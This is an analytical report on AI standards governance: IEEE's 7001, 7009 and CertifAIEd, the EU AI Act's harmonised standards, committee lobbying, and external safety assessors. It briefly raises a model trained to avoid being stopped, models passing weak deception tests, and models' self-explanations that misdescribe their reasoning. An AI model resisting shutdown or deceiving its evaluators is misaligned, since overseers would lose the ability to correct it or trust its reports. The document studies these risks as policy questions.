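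The maker of a large language model could reach the lower levels for users with clear documentation, and could help investigators by recording prompts, outputs and the actions the model took with other software. The requirement for an explanation is harder to meet. Any chatbot will give a fluent answer when a user asks why it did something, but that answer is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its decision. An assessor who checked only that an explanation appeared would give the company too much credit, but checking whether the explanation is true is a research problem. Even an accurate score of 5 would not mean that the model was safe, since a system can be transparent about a harmful decision.

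### IEEE 7009: failing safely

A fail-safe mechanism puts a system into a safe condition when something goes wrong, such as train brakes that clamp shut when they lose air pressure. IEEE 7009 covers these mechanisms for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, and IEEE SA presents it as a baseline of methods and tools for developers, users and regulators. It is the published standard closest to the safety concerns of the 2016 chapter on advanced AI.

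In the 2017 request, IEEE SA promised procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. That scale does not appear in IEEE's summary of the finished standard.

The working group did read widely. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, a short guide to that reading, Wallace, who chairs the group, counts 505 background sources for the standard and its planned extension, including 365 systematic reviews and 70 empirical studies. Wallace cautions that a source's inclusion does not mean it influenced the text. The list also does not test whether the standard prevents accidents.

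The standard has limited relevance to a language model that only answers questions, because the model takes no action that an operator could interrupt. It matters more for an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. The developer would need ways to detect a failure and respond to it, perhaps by cutting off the agent's access to other software or handing control to a person. Choosing the safe condition can be difficult, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may do more damage than one that finishes.

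The standard is also limited in what it can do for advanced AI by the kind of failure the working group had in mind. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Pullum and colleagues, 2021) named three sources of failure: stress from the surroundings, a poor internal model of those surroundings, and worn components. A model that competently pursues the wrong objective has not failed in any of these ways. IEEE's summary does not mention corrigibility either, so a developer could build an emergency stop without asking whether training had given the model a reason to avoid being stopped. IEEE 7009 covers what the 2016 chapter treated as a backup, but not the chapter's requirement that the system should not need one.

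The extension, P7009.1, may come closer. According to IEEE SA's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, it will support interventions when a system in operation shows "anomalous behavior". That wording could cover an agent with a bad objective as well as one with a fault, provided that its operators notice the behavior. IEEE approved the project in November 2024, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still listed the standard as forthcoming in June 2026.

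### CertifAIEd

IEEE also certifies individual AI products through a programme called CertifAIEd. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification*, the company and IEEE-authorised experts first agree on the scope, then profile the product's ethical risks to determine which criteria apply. The assessors check the product against these criteria using evidence the company supplies, and a product that meets them receives the mark.

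The four sets of criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessment may use all four or any selection of them, according to IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*. A buyer therefore needs to find out which sets a particular certificate covers. None of the sets is specifically about safe failure or keeping a system under its operators' control.

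Digicust, an Austrian logistics start-up with a CertifAIEd certificate, says in a published account that the programme's criteria come from IEEE 7000. The link seems weak, because IEEE dates the programme's design from 2018, three years before IEEE 7000 came out, and CertifAIEd starts from a fixed list of values, which Spiekermann and Winkler advise against. A certificate is therefore poor evidence that a company followed IEEE 7000.

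IEEE SA's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* names about 300 authorised assessors around the world. Far fewer certificate holders are publicly named. IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (2021) announced that Vienna was the first city to obtain a certificate, after a pilot with Wiener Stadtwerke, the municipal utility company. Digicust followed in 2024, after a process of roughly a year, with the first such certificate issued by the German testing company TÜV SÜD (2024). IEEE keeps a registry of certified products, so there may well be others. Both of these holders are Austrian, although IEEE markets the scheme as "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI".

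Wiener Stadtwerke used an IEEE template to write a "Case for Ethics" of about 150 pages, according to company slides that Digital Austria (2022) published. Its evidence included strategy papers, organisation charts, role definitions, meeting minutes, screenshots, technical documentation and data analysis results. Much of this concerns how the company organises itself. The data analysis and technical material are the most likely to show how the software treats people.

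IEEE SA now also offers a cheaper mark, described in *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program*. A licensed assessor can carry out a basic review, and the company may then list its product as "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" for $499 a year. IEEE states that this review does not meet the requirements for certification, but customers who see the two similar logos may not realise this.

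IEEE SA's *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage* promises certified companies faster sales, more consumer trust and lower insurance premiums. It gives no measurements of these benefits, and Vienna is the only case it names. Neither the Vienna nor the Digicust announcement is a study of what certification changed. A convincing study would compare error rates, complaints or unequal treatment before and after certification, ideally alongside similar uncertified products.

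### Empathy, generative AI and procurement

Spiekermann and Winkler recount that in 2017 a user who told Amazon's Alexa "I am so sad" got the reply "I wish I had arms to cuddle you". The assistant from the Russian company Yandex answered that nobody had said life was a fun event. IEEE 7014 covers systems that emulate human empathy, as Alexa did here. IEEE SA says the standard contains guidance and actions for developing, deploying and decommissioning them. Decommissioning matters because a company that shuts down a companion app may be ending what its users experience as a relationship. IEEE 7014.1, from 2026, extends this to general-purpose AI that acts as a person's partner. It applies to the makers of large language models more directly than most of the series does, but as a recommended practice it is also one of the less demanding documents.

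The projects on generative AI are at an earlier stage. P7018 will cover security risks and leaks of private data in generative models, and P7022 will cover requirements for trustworthy generative and agentic AI in businesses. Outside the P7000 series, P3419 will set criteria for evaluating large language models. In 2026, IEEE SA (2026) approved a similar project, P3982, for models that handle both images and text. Security and evaluation are reasonable places to start, since both allow fairly concrete tests. None of these projects mentions systems resisting their operators in its title or published scope.

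IEEE 3119, published in 2025, gives government bodies common definitions and a process for considering the public interest when they buy AI and automated decision systems. It could be more effective than another standard for developers, because suppliers can ignore voluntary advice with few consequences but will lose the contract if they ignore the same conditions in a tender and the public agency enforces them.

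## Is a standards body a good place to govern AI risk?

Standards bodies are good at turning a broad duty into instructions that engineers in many countries can follow. Whether anyone follows them depends mostly on governments, customers and insurers. The European Union has built AI standards into its law. As critics often warn, those standards are late, and companies have had a large part in writing them. Standards bodies have so far done little about the most advanced AI.

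### The case for

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, argued for using standards bodies to reduce the risks of increasingly capable AI, including threats to human survival. He worried that countries competing for AI companies would loosen their rules, and he thought it easier to work through existing international bodies than to found a new one. Experts write the text in a standards body, whereas legislators hear some expert testimony and write the law themselves. Standards bodies also have long experience of settling technical disagreements, which they can do partly because they do not require unanimity. Their standards are used internationally, and by 2017 organisations in 159 countries held certificates for ISO's information security standard.

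Cihon separates standards that companies want to follow from those they would rather ignore. Laptop makers want to follow the Wi-Fi standard because otherwise their laptops could not connect. A factory that ignores a pollution standard saves money but harms its neighbours. Each factory may do better by polluting, whatever the others do, even if all of them would be better off if everyone obeyed the standard. Many AI safety measures resemble pollution controls, so somebody outside the company has to make compliance worthwhile.

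Governing risk through standards can work. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, had over 360,000 certifications in 2017, even though certifying one facility could cost more than $100,000. But Cihon concedes that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems, and he expects AI standards to be only a partial solution too.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

The obvious objection is that nobody has to comply. Cihon's answer is that other institutions can supply the compulsion:

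- **Procurement.** A manager at the US Department of Defense can cite a standard when inviting bids, write it into the contract and then judge the supplier by it. Large companies can make similar demands of their own suppliers.
- **Liability and insurance.** Following a recognised standard can protect a company in a lawsuit and lower its premiums.
- **Law.** A government can require compliance with a standard. World Trade Organization rules also tell members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

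A rule in one large market can spread to others. After the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the manufacturer DuPont lobbied for a global ban so that its foreign competitors would face the same limits.

IEEE has fewer of these levers than ISO. In 2019 Cihon found government regulations that mandated ISO standards but none that mandated IEEE's. IEEE had not declared until 2017 that it followed the World Trade Organization's principles for international standards, and no dispute had tested the claim. He therefore judged the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) a more promising place for long-term work, even though IEEE's projects were further along.

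All these pressures to follow a standard are weaker for research inside a laboratory. Customers can refuse to buy an unsafe product, but a company that trains a powerful model only for its own use has no customers to satisfy. The trade rules do not cover basic research either. Cihon concluded that a safety standard for such research was unlikely to emerge without a concerted effort by AI researchers. Few of the leading laboratories were taking part in standards work, and only Google and Microsoft among them had joined the American committee that feeds into ISO and IEC's work on AI.

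### Harmonised standards and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for providers of "high-risk" AI systems in fields such as education, employment and critical infrastructure. They must manage risks, govern their data, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other things. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

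1. The Commission asks a recognised European standards organisation to write a standard.
2. The organisation drafts it and puts it out for public comment.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers.

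A company may show compliance in other ways, but following the standard is easiest. This is a good answer to the complaint that voluntary standards have no force.

EU law recognises three organisations to write harmonised standards: CEN, CENELEC (electrical technology) and ETSI (telecommunications). IEEE is not one of them, so it cannot write these standards. The Commission gave the AI work to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee is JTC 21. According to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of corporate lobbying, the Commission reportedly left out ETSI because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

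CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards under long-standing agreements with ISO and IEC. An IEEE standard can follow the same path if ISO and IEC adopt it first, as they did with IEEE 7000.

### How IEEE's standards compared with the Act

In *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) compared eight IEEE documents with the draft EU AI Act. Five were standards or draft standards, and three were sets of certification criteria. Two experts reviewed each document separately and then agreed on a joint assessment.

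They thought the draft on algorithmic bias, later IEEE 7003, was well ahead of the equivalent work at ISO and IEC. The transparency draft, later IEEE 7001, was useful for record-keeping and human oversight because it set out how developers should log a system's decisions and internal events. But its highest levels required explanations that might depend on experimental research methods, whereas the Commission had asked for established methods.

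IEEE 7000 did well on risk management in a review of standards against the EU AI Act. It was more prescriptive than the ISO and IEC standards in the review, and more closely tied to the product. However, it mostly covered the design stages, while the Act requires risk management throughout a system's life. A company could also follow IEEE 7000 correctly and still choose ethical criteria that missed the risks the Act was written to address.

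Soler Garrido and colleagues encouraged European drafters to find ways of using this material. They assessed the texts, many of them unfinished, not how the standards worked in companies. Even so, the comparison shows that IEEE had usable content early. IEEE published its bias standard in 2024, while JTC 21 was still revising its own in early 2026. Of the two, only JTC 21's can become a harmonised standard.

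### Slower than the technology

The European Commission wanted the standards in 2025. In January 2026 the draft on quality management failed its vote because too few countries supported it and they represented too little of the population. The draft attracted 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. In February the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had not yet cited any harmonised standards for the AI Act, whose main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August.

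The EU then postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and the other high-risk deadline is in August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and began on 2 August 2026. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and the EU had only bought itself time.

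Much of the delay came from trying to reach consensus. The Joint Research Centre found that committee members had trouble agreeing on which new standards to write and what each should cover. An argument over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, delayed the work by more than a year. Large American companies wanted to use it for the Act's quality management requirement. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the standard dealt with organisations and their processes, while the Act dealt with products.

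In defence of standards bodies, legislation is slow too. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Some standards, such as a format for logging an AI system's actions, can also stay useful through several generations of models, though a test of the models' abilities may be out of date within months. The greater danger is making legal protection depend on a committee's timetable. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards fall short, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead.

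### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of the people who write their standards, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources. It found 143 people who appeared to belong to JTC 21:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
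| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the list. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on it. The count leaves out members who do not mention the committee online, and the researchers could not confirm every membership.

The Commission replied with a spring 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. But only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered. If 74 of them, a bare majority, came from those groups and everyone who did not answer worked for industry, those groups would make up 38% of the committee. The "independents" in the survey might also include some consultants. Neither count shows who has the majority.

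Who has time to draft a standard may matter more than how many people take part. One member of a national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. A multinational can join the national body in each country where it has a branch. Another expert recalled that people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Consumer groups and trade unions have a legal right to take part at European level, but they cannot vote.

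The Commission argues that drafters need industry's technical knowledge, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It also funds some of the groups that counter industry's influence. The consumer body ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the trade union confederation receives €366,000. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management. These groups provide a real check, although a large technology company can easily outspend them.

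The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) closed the Observatory's complaint on 25 November without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission reviews the standards properly, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so it does not show that the committees are balanced.

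IEEE is easier to enter. Cihon noted that anyone could join a P7000 working group by contacting it, without going through a national delegation. But only people from organisations with an advanced corporate membership could help write IEEE's certification criteria. Even where participation is open, people still need a way to fund their time.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

The EU AI Act requires providers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Engineers can measure how often a hiring program rejects qualified women, but they cannot determine from engineering alone how large a gap between men's and women's rejection rates is tolerable. Earlier harmonised standards dealt mainly with product safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. With the Act, the EU is using such standards for the first time to show compliance with fundamental rights.

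The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a definition can contain a value judgement. The standard defines "risk" as risk to the organisation. One expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that this definition could let a company weigh people's rights against its own profits, and that nobody at ISO and IEC had challenged it until the European work began. The worry about private bodies was therefore justified, but public review caught the problem, and the Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable.

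That review has limits. The Commission can reject a finished standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one already in use, but the Commission is not allowed to dictate the technical content during drafting. It would be better for legislators to decide how much harm is tolerable and for engineers to work out how to measure it.

A company can complete every step of a process standard and still sell a discriminatory system. Hallensleben accepted that a focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, similarly thinks the IEEE 7000 series and the AI Act often lack enforceable controls. He proposes requiring a model to meet measured thresholds before it moves to the next stage of development, but he has not yet tested whether they improve results.

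In its checklist for harmonised standards, the Commission likewise asks for reproducible tests and for requirements on the product, not on the company's competence or resources. Where no reliable test exists, a process standard is still worth having because it can at least give investigators a record of what the company knew and what it did about it.

### Is frontier safety ready for standards?

The European experience offers little direct evidence about the most advanced models, because the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, the EU turned to a voluntary code of practice. The argument about influence continued over the code. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reported claims by Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others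 had privileged access to the drafting.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found broad agreement that standards matter for frontier safety but little clarity about which kind people wanted. ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency have since promised to do more, issuing a joint statement on AI standards in December 2025 at a summit in Seoul with more than 300 participants from 65 countries (ISO, *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025). The attendance is evidence of reach, but the statement of commitment contains nothing that a laboratory could test.

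Cihon thought that standards bodies could help researchers agree on which methods were mature enough to standardise. But if they agree too early, a standard could endorse a weak test for deception. Companies would then train and select models that pass it, and regulators might stop asking for anything better. For now, it would be safer to standardise definitions, records and reporting than to certify that a frontier model is safe.

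### What a standard could add to the other venues

Most of the practical work of governing advanced AI now happens outside standards bodies. The leading companies have safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities require. A company can revise its framework quickly and can use its internal rules to stop a product. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) described how OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of company standards. But the company that sets and applies these rules can also relax them.

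Government institutes can check some of the results. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Even so, the test shows far more about what the models can do than an audit of OpenAI's procedures would.

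Companies have also begun to give outside assessors internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

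These assessors can see things that a certifier working from a company's documents would miss. But each company negotiates its own terms, so the assessors' reports will be hard to compare. If METR publishes ten pages of concerns about one laboratory and two pages about another, the second laboratory may be safer, or METR may have seen less of it.

A standard could help here without settling the science. It could require every report to state what the assessors asked to see, what the company refused, how much it redacted and how long it delayed publication. It could also set minimum terms for the assessors' pay and dismissal, and say whom they should alert about urgent findings. Governments and large customers could give the standard some force by writing these conditions into contracts. A standard could also specify who appoints the assessors, which the 2016 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*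 left open for its review boards. A power to stop a project, however, would probably need a law.
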